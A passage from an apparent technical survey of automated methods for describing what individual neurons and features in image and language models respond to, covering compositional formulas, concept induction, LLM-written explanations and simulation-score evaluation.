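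The same search works on text. The researchers applied it to a model that reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their list contained the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, recorded separately for each sentence, plus several levels of word overlap between the sentences. Many neurons followed crude rules. One fired when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and pushed the model towards "contradiction". Another fired when the sentences shared most of their words.

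The image network was more accurate when well-described neurons were active (a correlation of 0.31 between a neuron's IoU and accuracy), but the text model was less accurate (−0.60). The researchers attribute this to the text list, which contained only surface features, so a neuron that fits it well is probably using a shortcut. A high IoU therefore means only that a neuron matches the list, and whether such neurons go with better accuracy depends on which concepts the list contains.

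Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it never revisits an early choice. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a slower search that always finds the best formula up to a given length. On a dataset with many overlapping labels, beam search returned a different formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of the neurons in three image networks. The scores hardly changed; in the first network, for example, the average IoU of the affected neurons rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

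The changes in meaning seem more important. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no such scene, so nothing supports this. The slower search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". This definition has the same score but applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

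### Weaker activations

These formulas describe only a neuron's strongest responses. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's activations into five ranges, then searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. For one neuron, the formulas described streets in increasingly specific contexts as the activation rose. For another, they included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. When the researchers required the concepts in all five ranges to be related, they judged about 85% of neurons to be polysemantic, compared with 31% when they considered only the highest activations. They caution that this judgement is subjective.

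The average IoU was highest in the lowest range, at 0.27, and lowest in the highest range, at 0.09. But the formulas in the lowest range were mostly combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the program returned the same kind of formula for untrained networks. These are default answers, which the program gives when the activity matches no particular concept. In one trained network, 93% of the neurons examined had a default answer in the lowest range. Comparing scores between ranges would therefore favor the least informative definitions.

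Five formulas of three concepts also give the reader up to 15 concepts to combine. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, consider this too hard to understand and define a neuron by a weighted sum instead:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the image shows the concept. It comes either from human labels, which set it to 1 or 0, or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches an image. The program first fits a regression that sets most of the weights to zero. It then builds the definition one concept at a time, and stops at ten concepts or when adding another would hardly improve the predictions.

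For one neuron, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The weights show that sleds have a weaker effect than the other two, which "snowmobile OR ski OR sled" would leave out. The same neuron also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations. Methods that use only the strongest activations missed this response, and the strongest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's effect on the network.

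Oikarinen and Weng tested the sums on images not used to fit them. For a layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38 with SigLIP's labels, 0.29 with human labels, and 0.12 for Network Dissection. The SigLIP version had a longer list of concepts, which included 6,800 English nouns. It may also have benefited because another SigLIP model labeled the concepts in the test images, although it kept its lead when a different kind of model labeled them.

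A correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation unexplained. A sum also can't express that two concepts matter only in combination, which a formula can do with AND. Sums seem better suited to neurons whose response varies in strength, and formulas to neurons that respond only to a particular combination of concepts.

### Reasoning over a large hierarchy

A longer list is less likely to lack the right concept. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, used a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. Their method, concept induction, takes a set of images that activate a neuron and a set that don't, and searches for a class that includes the first set and excludes the second. If a neuron fires for cars, trucks and motorcycles but not for bicycles or pedestrians, the program could propose "motor vehicle".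 The program finds classes by logical deduction, so a person can follow each step. It ranks the candidates by coverage, the proportion of all the images that a class puts on the correct side.

The two sets depend on what counts as activating the neuron. The 2023 paper tried three rules, one of which split the images at half of the neuron's maximum activation. Under that rule, the 50 best candidates for one neuron contained 15 different concepts, from "arm" and "ceiling" to "windowpane". Together these concepts describe a furnished room, so they don't identify which part of it the neuron detects. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) counted an image as positive if it reached 80% of the neuron's maximum and as negative if it stayed at or below 20%. They left out the images in between and kept only the best candidate.

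They then tested each label on new images from a Google search. One neuron, labelled "crosswalk", fired on 165 of 186 new crosswalk images (88.7%) and on 28.9% of the images retrieved for other labels. The researchers accepted a label if the neuron fired on at least 80% of the new images for that label, a cut-off they call "somewhat arbitrary".

A later tutorial, *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, shows why this test is needed. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues labelled 64 neurons in a second image network, and 32 of the labels passed. One label that failed, "little bear" together with "cabinet dresser", had a coverage of 0.96 on the original images, but the neuron fired on none of the new images for that label. The two rare objects had probably appeared in the right photographs by coincidence.

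However, the 80% rule measures only how often a neuron fires on images of the labeled concept, not how often it fires on other images. The label "fence" passed because the neuron fired on 98.8% of fence images, but it also fired on 77.9% of the other images. The label therefore doesn't show that the neuron is a fence detector, and the tutorial attaches an error margin to each label for this reason. The test also depends on the search engine returning images of the right concept. In the 2023 study, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name, and the researchers left them in.

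The hierarchy has 2 million classes, but the program can use only those it can reach from the objects that annotators labelled in the images. It matches these labels to Wikipedia classes by exact spelling. It can generalise from "car" to "motor vehicle", but it can't propose vertical rails if nobody labelled anything of that kind.

In the 2024 paper, Dalal and colleagues compare concept induction with two alternatives. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to match the activating images against 20,000 common English words, so it needs no human labels. GPT-4, a language model, received the names of the objects in both sets of images and proposed what distinguished the two sets. Concept induction produced 19 different labels that passed the Google test, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best. But GPT-4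 found a passing label for more neurons, 27, compared with 20 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect.

### Who writes the list?

Most of these methods still need people to label images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead lets the user write any list of concepts and uses a segmentation model to outline them in the images. On a network that recognises scenes, the resulting formulas matched the neurons about as well as formulas from human outlines. In the highest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones.

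The advantage is clearer for specialised networks. The researchers had no suitable human outlines for a network that identifies bird species, so they first tried existing outlines of everyday scenes. One result was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, which would normally be an excellent score. The program always returns the best match on its list, even if nothing on the list is relevant. The researchers then wrote a list suited to birds, with species, colours and body parts. In a study, 100 participants gave labels from this list an average relevance rating of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the scene labels.

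Users can also revise the list after seeing the results. One neuron received a formula of "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms, but the images suggested that it responded to shops. When the researchers added the missing concepts, the program included them and the IoU rose. Because the researchers changed only the list, the program would have ignored "shop" if it had fitted worse. This protects against users who prefer a certain answer, but the program will still miss the right concept if it is missing from the list and they don't think to add it.

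People therefore make a few decisions that affect all the neurons, instead of judging each one. They mainly choose which concepts to list, who or what labels the images, and which activations count. A mistake in any of these choices can distort thousands of definitions. But the choices are on record, so another researcher can change the threshold or the list and run the program again, which is much harder to do with an annotator's intuition.

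The most serious weakness of a fixed list is that a definition can't contain anything outside it. Adding concepts helps only when someone suspects what is missing, and a neuron that detects something people have no word for will get an approximation at best. The advantage is that each concept has a fixed meaning, which is the set of regions labeled with it. "Water" covers the same pixels for every neuron, whereas someone reading an ordinary sentence about water would have to decide whether a full bathtub counts. Anyone with the dataset can also recompute a definition's score.

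But this meaning is fixed only within one set of labels. La Rosa and Gilpin found a neuron that was defined as "cdplayer" using the human-drawn outlines and "videoplayer" using the model's, although both labels probably marked the same kind of device. In the highest activation range, the definitions from the two sets of outlines shared only 56% of their concepts.

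## How does a language model write a definition in its own words?

A language model can describe the vertical-rail neuron as "vertical rails" even if nobody has put that phrase on a list, whereas a program with a fixed list could describe it only as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". But the model can also write many other plausible phrases, so it needs good evidence about the neuron and a way to choose between drafts.

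### Choosing the most specific caption

MILAN, the program that learned from 60,000 human descriptions of image neurons, was an early attempt at this. For each neuron, a captioning network proposes descriptions of the same 15 marked images that an annotator would see. The likeliest caption is often a bland one, since "animals" is a safe thing to say about many sets of images. MILAN therefore looks for a caption that is likely for this neuron but unlikely for neurons in general. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* expresses this as pointwise mutual information:

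score(d) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here d is a caption and E is the neuron's set of image regions. The captioning network estimates the first probability, which is the chance that a person would describe those regions with d. The second is the chance that a person would use d regardless of the neuron, which a small language model estimates from the text of the human descriptions alone.

Used at full strength, the second term causes a new problem. It penalises common words such as "the", so it favours broken phrases that nobody would write. The researchers therefore multiply it by 0.2. One of their neurons responds to grass near animals, and some invented probabilities show what the weight does:

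| Caption | p(d \| E) | p(d) | Score without second term | Full weight | Weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | **−2.30** | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| grass near animals | 0.04 | 0.0002 | −3.22 | 5.30 | **−1.52** |
| grass animals | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | **6.91** | −4.14 |

MILAN can't score every possible sentence, so it collects 50 captions that the captioning network considers likely and ranks only those.

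The researchers tested MILAN on four image networks, each time training it without that network's neurons. Its descriptions were closer to the human ones than Network Dissection's labels were, with a BERTScore of 0.38 against 0.24 on one network. Without the second term, MILAN scored 0.34 on that network. On another network, the term made almost no difference (0.31 against 0.30).

MILAN also made mistakes that a fixed list would have prevented, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Some of its descriptions were vague ("similar color patterns"), and its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. MILAN doesn't use a fixed list, but it learned to describe neurons from a limited set of examples and does worse on things those examples didn't cover.

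### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

General-purpose language models made it possible to skip the human descriptions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project, showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token and asked what the neuron responds to. The project did this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A simulator then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well those predictions matched the true activations. Most of the later methods below also use an explainer and a simulator.

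The OpenAI team noticed that the explanations were often too broad and tried having them revised. Broad explanations are to be expected, since activations alone don't show which earlier words made a neuron fire.

### Writing from impact profiles

Suppose the word "Dallas" in a question makes a neuron fire on the word "Answer" at the end. An explainer given the neuron's input impacts gets a mark on "Dallas", which is much more informative than the mark on "Answer" it would get from activations.

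Arora and colleagues built ADAG around input impacts because the causes of a neuron's activation are often far from where it fires. Their evidence, mentioned earlier, is that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They tested 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta, using the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron's effects can be distant too. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was on a token before the last one.

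These figures and ADAG's profiles both leave out the special token that opens every text. In later layers this token receives most of the impact, probably because attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) tends to go to it when no other token is relevant. There is little about this token to put in a definition, but leaving it out means that a late neuron's profile accounts for less than half of the total impact.

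For each neuron and prompt, ADAG computes two lists of numbers:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to next token j = a × ∂yⱼ/∂a

The first list is an impact profile like the one computed for the credit neuron. Here, though, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents a token, so the calculation multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the results. In the second list, yⱼ is the score the model gives a possible next token, and the product estimates the neuron's output effect on that score. ADAG modifies the gradient so that each nonlinear function acts as a fixed multiplier. The impacts on an output then add up to that output, which ordinary gradient times input doesn't guarantee.

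Thousands of neurons may contribute to one answer, many of them in similar ways, so ADAG describes them in groups. It first discards neurons with very small contributions. For each pair of remaining neurons, it computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions and of their output contributions (1 means the same pattern, −1 the opposite), and sets negative values to 0. It then combines the two similarities, a and b, with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), and averages the result over the prompts where both neurons appear.

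The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. For example, two neurons might both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, while one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, with an output similarity of −0.8. Their combined similarity is 0, so the neurons are unlikely to share a definition. If the output similarity were 0.3 instead, the harmonic mean would be 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary mean.

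A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups. On a set of questions about state capitals, ADAG put practically no neurons with completely opposite output effects in the same group, while three standard clustering methods did so for 10 to 23% of pairs. But ADAG's groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and around 0 means overlapping ones. The researchers also choose the number of groups by hand (64 for the capitals), and a different number would have led to different definitions.

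ADAG averages the profiles of the neurons in each group, then describes the group's inputs and outputs separately. For the inputs, it puts double braces around the tokens with the highest impact and passes the marked prompts to a small model that Transluce, an AI research organisation, trained to describe neurons. For the outputs, it gives Claude Haiku 4.5 the possible next tokens with scores from −10 to 10.

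Each explainer writes several drafts, a simulator scores them, and ADAG keeps the best one of each kind. Writing 20 drafts of the input descriptions instead of 5 raised the best scores considerably. On groups assembled by hand, the best of 20 drafts scored about as well as an expert's descriptions for inputs and better than the expert's for outputs.

Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both descriptions of each group and labels the group in one to three words. Its instructions call for distinctive labels, rule out vague words such as "focus" and "recall", and have it put "not[...]" around the label of any group that suppresses its outputs.

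The explainer for the inputs receives much less than the full profile. Tokens whose impacts passed a threshold are marked, but the sizes of those impacts are left out, and tokens with negative impacts get no mark. If ADAG described the credit neuron this way, the information the explainer received would not show that a long credit history counts against the other inputs.

Its instructions also seem to fit activations better than impacts. They tell the explainer that the neuron fires on the marked tokens and can depend only on the words before them. But when the tokens are marked by impact, "Dallas" can be marked even though the neuron fires later, on "Answer". The neuron can then depend on words that come after "Dallas", so the explainer may rule out a correct description.

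### The state-capitals example

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues checked ADAG's labels by zeroing the activations of one group at a time.

| Group set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Likeliest other answer |
|---|---|---|
| capital city first token | not among the top five | Texas (93.4%) |
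| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma (22.1%) |
| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% | Texas (1.2%) |
| Iowa Cedar Rapids | 96.1% | Texas (1.8%) |

All four results fit the labels. Removing the group that starts the names of capitals makes the model give the state instead of its capital. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group makes it identify the state in question with less certainty. Removing a group that suppresses southern capitals makes "Austin" slightly more likely, and removing one about Iowa changes almost nothing.

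In another example, the model tended to answer a question about Georgia with "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Removing almost any single group didn't change this, but when the researchers removed a group labelled "state name bias", "Atlanta" became the most likely answer.

But these experiments mostly test what a group does to the answer, which is only half of the definition. The descriptions of what activates the groups are less convincing. For "Dallas Texas", the winning input description is "mentions of specific locations including cities", and its examples include "hard drinks" and "visited" as well as Dallas. The output description is about capitals and major cities in general. A reader who sees only the short label wouldn't know that it is clearer than either of the descriptions it is supposed to summarise.

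The labels are also unstable. Many differ between the paper's two lists of the groups, probably because the summariser ran more than once. Group 44 is "Dallas Texas" in one list and "Texas Dallas" in the other, which is harmless. But group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other, and group 51 is either "not[Warwick geography]" or "not[factual answers]". The two labels for each of these groups would lead to quite different predictions about new questions.

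On a set of addition problems, ADAG gave at least four groups the same label, "not[correct sums]". The shared label may be fair if the groups do similar things, but a reader can't tell from it how they differ.

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (August 2026) uses a simpler method, without impact profiles. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five top-activating passages and the next words that the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then proposes groups based on the descriptions of the 50 most influential features. It assigns the remaining features to groups in batches of 50, and finally merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph, and the same work can take a researcher one to two hours.

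On 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas, the method found a group for that step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were there but the model didn't group them. So full profiles don't seem necessary for finding the main step in an easy question. But the researchers used a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and looked mostly at features instead of neurons. Features are often easier to describe from examples alone.

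Their method did worse on arithmetic, where its groups were too coarse to show how the model is known to add. They point out that it ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt, and the impacts between features. ADAG's repeated labels for addition suggest that including the impacts between features is not enough.

### Several definitions for one neuron

A single description can't cover everything a polysemantic neuron responds to. For example, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) found that neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL responds to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things. The same neuron had looked "possibly monosemantic" in OpenAI's results.

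PRISM finds such meanings by collecting 1,000 passages spread over the top 1% of a neuron's activations, rather than only the few strongest examples. Another model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the passages into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 passages with the highest activation in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and writes one description per cluster. Kopf and colleagues first tried smaller models, but these wrote poor or generic descriptions.

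Each description was scored by how often the neuron was more active on texts generated to fit the description than on ordinary text. A useless description would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |
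| Five descriptions of other neurons, best of five | 0.65 | not tested |

The earlier method is OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL, and a method that also uses output effects for Llama. Kopf and colleagues conclude that PRISM's descriptions are more accurate, but they base this on the best of five descriptions, and a set of five is more likely to include a good one. The last row shows how much this matters, since the best of five descriptions belonging to other neurons does as well as OpenAI's single description of the right neuron.

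The fair baseline for the 0.85 is therefore 0.65. The difference is still large, so PRISM usually finds at least one description that fits. But the other four average only 0.60, and a reader who receives all five isn't told which to trust.

PRISM also writes five descriptions for every neuron, whether or not the neuron has five meanings. For one neuron that responds to times and durations, it gave almost every cluster a slightly different version of "units of time". It detects this repetition by measuring how similar the five descriptions are, and treats high similarity as a sign that the neuron has a single meaning.

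*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of definitions vary. GPT-4o first writes several broad drafts from a neuron's top-activating texts, then splits them into statements that each give a single condition. A clustering algorithm groups statements with similar meanings, and the most typical statement in each group becomes a draft definition. GPT-4o then revises the drafts for up to five rounds. In each round, it reads the earlier versions with their simulation scores and proposes eight new ones, and the program keeps the highest-scoring version.

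The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the average simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for instance from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. But Liu and colleagues compare these scores only with their own method before rewriting, so they show that rewriting helps, but not that several definitions predict a neuron better than one does. They also chose the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, and these may well have more meanings than usual.

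Some of the extra meanings are also not really separate. Transluce's method described one neuron as firing on the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Each of these includes the one before it. The third is the least plausible, because the cities in Transluce's description are all American. "American college towns" would probably have been a better description than any of the three.

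The process can also lose a meaning. In the paper's worked example, one of the three first drafts says that the neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute". GPT-4o correctly turned this into separate statements, but none of the six final definitions mentions calculation, and the paper doesn't explain why. Three of the six are about symbols or comments in computer code and overlap heavily.

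PRISM and NeuronScope both start from activations rather than input impacts, so they have difficulty distinguishing a neuron with two unrelated triggers from a neuron with one trigger that occurs in two kinds of text. Clustering impact profiles instead might help, because passages about different subjects would fall in the same cluster if the same word made the neuron fire in both. ADAG already compares impact profiles this way, but to group neurons rather than to separate one neuron's meanings.

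### Training a model to describe activations directly

All of these methods turn a neuron's behaviour into text before giving it to the explainer. Another approach is to give the explainer the numbers inside the network and train it to translate them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with features of Llama 3.1 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. A feature corresponds to a direction, a list of numbers as long as the lists the model uses for tokens. The researchers could therefore insert the direction into a question as if it were a word, and ask which inputs activate the feature.

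The explainer was trained on roughly 128,000 features from each layer, using existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, and tested on 1,550 features left out of the training. A language model scored how well each new description matched the existing one, from 0 to 100.

| Explainer | Match with existing description | Simulation score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
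| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Existing descriptions | 100 | 43.3 |

The trained Llama did much better than copying, so it didn't just memorise descriptions. Its descriptions scored slightly higher with the simulator than the ones it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the training descriptions. When trained on under 1% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score from the judge.

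Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because Llama explained itself better than Qwen explained it. The larger Llama 3.1 70B also did worse than the 8B model, scoring 63.9, but it reached 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' numbers. However, two close relatives of the 8B model, Llama 3 8B and the Instruct version, matched the existing descriptions as well as the model itself did. The advantage therefore seems to come from representing things similarly to the model being explained, rather than from being the same model.

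They also trained models to predict simple input impacts. Qwen3 8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, and a trained copy had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint. The trained copy was completely right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a trained Llama and 9% for Qwen without the training. But these impacts are on the model's answer rather than on a single neuron.

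There is little evidence yet that this approach works for neurons. In early experiments, Li and colleagues tried directions from other parts of the network, and the explainers had difficulty learning the descriptions. The researchers suspect that a direction has to come from the same kind of place in the network as where they insert it. Neuronpedia's descriptions also come from top-activating examples, so an explainer that learns to imitate the descriptions may repeat their weaknesses, such as leaving out distant causes.

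Activation Oracles (Karvonen and others, December 2025) and Predictive Concept Decoders (Vincent Huang and others, December 2025) also train language models to describe a network's internal states. According to Li and colleagues, both extend an earlier method in which a model learned to answer questions about another model's inputs by reading that other model's activations. This training doesn't require a separate description for every neuron.

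Direct explainers are convenient because, once trained, they produce an explanation in one step and need no collection of examples. But the reader gets a sentence without the numbers behind it. If ADAG labels a group "Dallas Texas", a sceptical reader can look up the profile and see which words had the largest impact. To check the same label from a direct explainer, the reader has to test it on new inputs or compute the profile separately. Li and colleagues recommend checking these explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

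## How is a definition tested against the neuron?

A definition predicts how a neuron will behave on new inputs, so researchers can test it by comparing those predictions with the neuron's real activations. This was easy for the bank's four test applicants because "credit strain" had an exact meaning. But "American college towns" has to be interpreted to get a prediction for each word of a newspaper article. In most work on language models, the simulator generates these predictions from the definition.

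### The simulation score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the simulation score for their GPT-2 XL project, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) follows much the same procedure with a newer model. The researchers record the neuron's activation on each token of passages that the explainer hasn't seen. The simulator reads the definition and the passages, but not the activations, and predicts each token's activation as a number from 0 to 10. In OpenAI's version, the simulator gives each number a probability, and the prediction is the average of the numbers weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the prediction is 7.4.

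The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction for it, and ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose the definition is "names of Texan cities" and the passage has four tokens:

| Token | Activation | Prediction | Activation minus 2.5 | Prediction minus 2 | Product |
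|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flew | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2 | 5 |
| to | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Dallas | 8 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| airport | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |

The products add up to 36. The squared differences add up to 43 for the activations and 34 for the predictions, so the score is 36/√(43 × 34), or 0.94. This is very high, even though the definition misses the weak activation on "airport" entirely, because the strong activation on "Dallas" dominates the sum.

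If we multiply every prediction by ten, to get 0, 10, 70 and 0, the top and bottom of the fraction both become ten times larger and the score is still 0.94. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proves that multiplying the predictions by any positive number, or adding any constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. A definition can therefore score well without indicating how strongly the neuron responds, as long as the relative strengths are right. OpenAI's procedure rescales the predictions to fit the neuron, but the scale comes from the neuron's activations, not from the definition.

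OpenAI also tried a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as its gold standard. It puts the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones and measures how much the network's next-word probabilities change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the replacement makes no difference, and 0 means it does no better than holding the neuron at its average. This test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found was a reasonable proxy.

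### Scores then and now

In 2023, OpenAI's definitions scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. The average score was 0.151, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its definitions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". The score is a correlation, so squaring it gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for after the best rescaling. That share is 64% for a score of 0.8 but only about 2% for 0.151.

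Scores have risen since then, but they depend heavily on the simulator and the test passages:

| Units | Simulator | Test passages | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | GPT-4 | Top-activating and random | 0.16 |
| 100 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | Mostly top-activating | 0.61 |
| The same 100 neurons | Llama 3.1 70B, not trained for it | Mostly top-activating | 0.38 |
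| 49 GPT-2 small features | Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers | Ordinary text | 0.33 |
| Features of the same kind | An open 8B model | Ordinary text | 0.19 |

The Llama figures come from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from Chen. For image features, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports averages from 0.20 to 0.35 for one type of sparse autoencoder, depending on the photo collection.

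The two Llama rows use the same definitions, so the difference of 0.23 comes from the simulator. Choi and colleagues trained the better simulator on definitions from a similar explainer. They warn that it may have learned connections between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't make. A high score would then show that the definition is useful to this simulator, but not necessarily to a person.

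A low score doesn't always mean the definition is bad either, since some neurons have no short definition. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for directions that were easier to define, alternating between writing a definition for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the simulator's predictions. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. The comparison somewhat favors the directions, because only the directions were adjusted to fit their definitions.

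### Test passages that are too easy

Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample of text may contain no strong activations. Tests therefore usually mix top-activating passages with random ones. OpenAI used five of each, while Choi and colleagues used 20 top-activating passages and five random ones.

This hides one of the most common faults, an overly broad definition. EleutherAI, a research group that develops software for these tests, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The definition "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator using it could mark every "stop" and still get a high score.

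For example, suppose "stop" makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens and follows "don't" or "won't" a fifth of the time, and that the feature is either on or off. On ordinary text, the broad definition would score about 0.45. In OpenAI's mixture, the five top passages would all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop". The five random 64-token passages would together have only about a 23% chance of containing a "stop" that doesn't follow either word. So in roughly three tests out of four, the random passages would contain no evidence against the broad definition, and it could get a perfect score.

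The mixture also lets a rule score without using the definition. OpenAI's files list the top-activating passages first, and Chen tried a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none in the rest. It scored 0.227 on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons in the table, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, which inflates its score somewhat, but a rule that ignores both the definition and the words still shouldn't beat GPT-4.

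Tests that take less compute can have similar problems. In fuzzing, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the definition. Neuronpedia crops its passages so that the strongest activation is usually on the middle token. A rule that answers yes whenever that token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The rule scored 88% under a different assumption about where the incorrect marks fell. The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut, although very few examples could have shown whether they did.

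Researchers can check that a definition matters by giving the simulator a definition that belongs to another feature. When Chen shuffled the definitions this way, Jev's score on ordinary text cut at random places fell from 0.331 to 0.013. This is good evidence that the definitions carry information, and researchers could easily report the same comparison with every simulation score.

### Does the neuron fire on all the named inputs, and only those?

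Under the strict standard from the first section, a neuron must fire on every input that its definition describes and on no others. Huang and colleagues used what they call the observational test to check 300 of OpenAI's definitions against this standard. All 300 had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

For each definition, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. If the definition was "days of the week", for example, the neuron should fire on "Thursday". The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed wrong or ambiguous ones. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the definition covered them.

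The neurons fired on only 64% of the inputs that these top-scoring definitions named (the precision), and the definitions covered only 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, while definitions paired with random neurons scored 0.

Some of the errors are strange. The "days of the week" neuron did not fire for "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for reflexive pronouns did not fire for "herself" but fired in a sentence about a doorknob.

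Among these 300 neurons, definitions with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly expected because the simulation scores varied little, all falling between 0.8 and 1. Still, someone choosing between two of these definitions couldn't rely on the simulation score.

The result also depends on the threshold, as it did for the credit neuron. Huang and colleagues count any activation above 0 as firing. A higher threshold would probably improve recall by removing the weak activations, but it would also reduce the share of named inputs that count as firing. Moving the threshold is therefore unlikely to fix both errors.

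Some definitions might fit several neurons together better than any one of them. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations of several neurons whether a definition applied. The F1 score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16 when the neurons had similar definitions, and from 0.29 to 0.69 when they were chosen at random. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the classifier more neurons rather than from the definitions.

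### Does changing the neuron change the behaviour?

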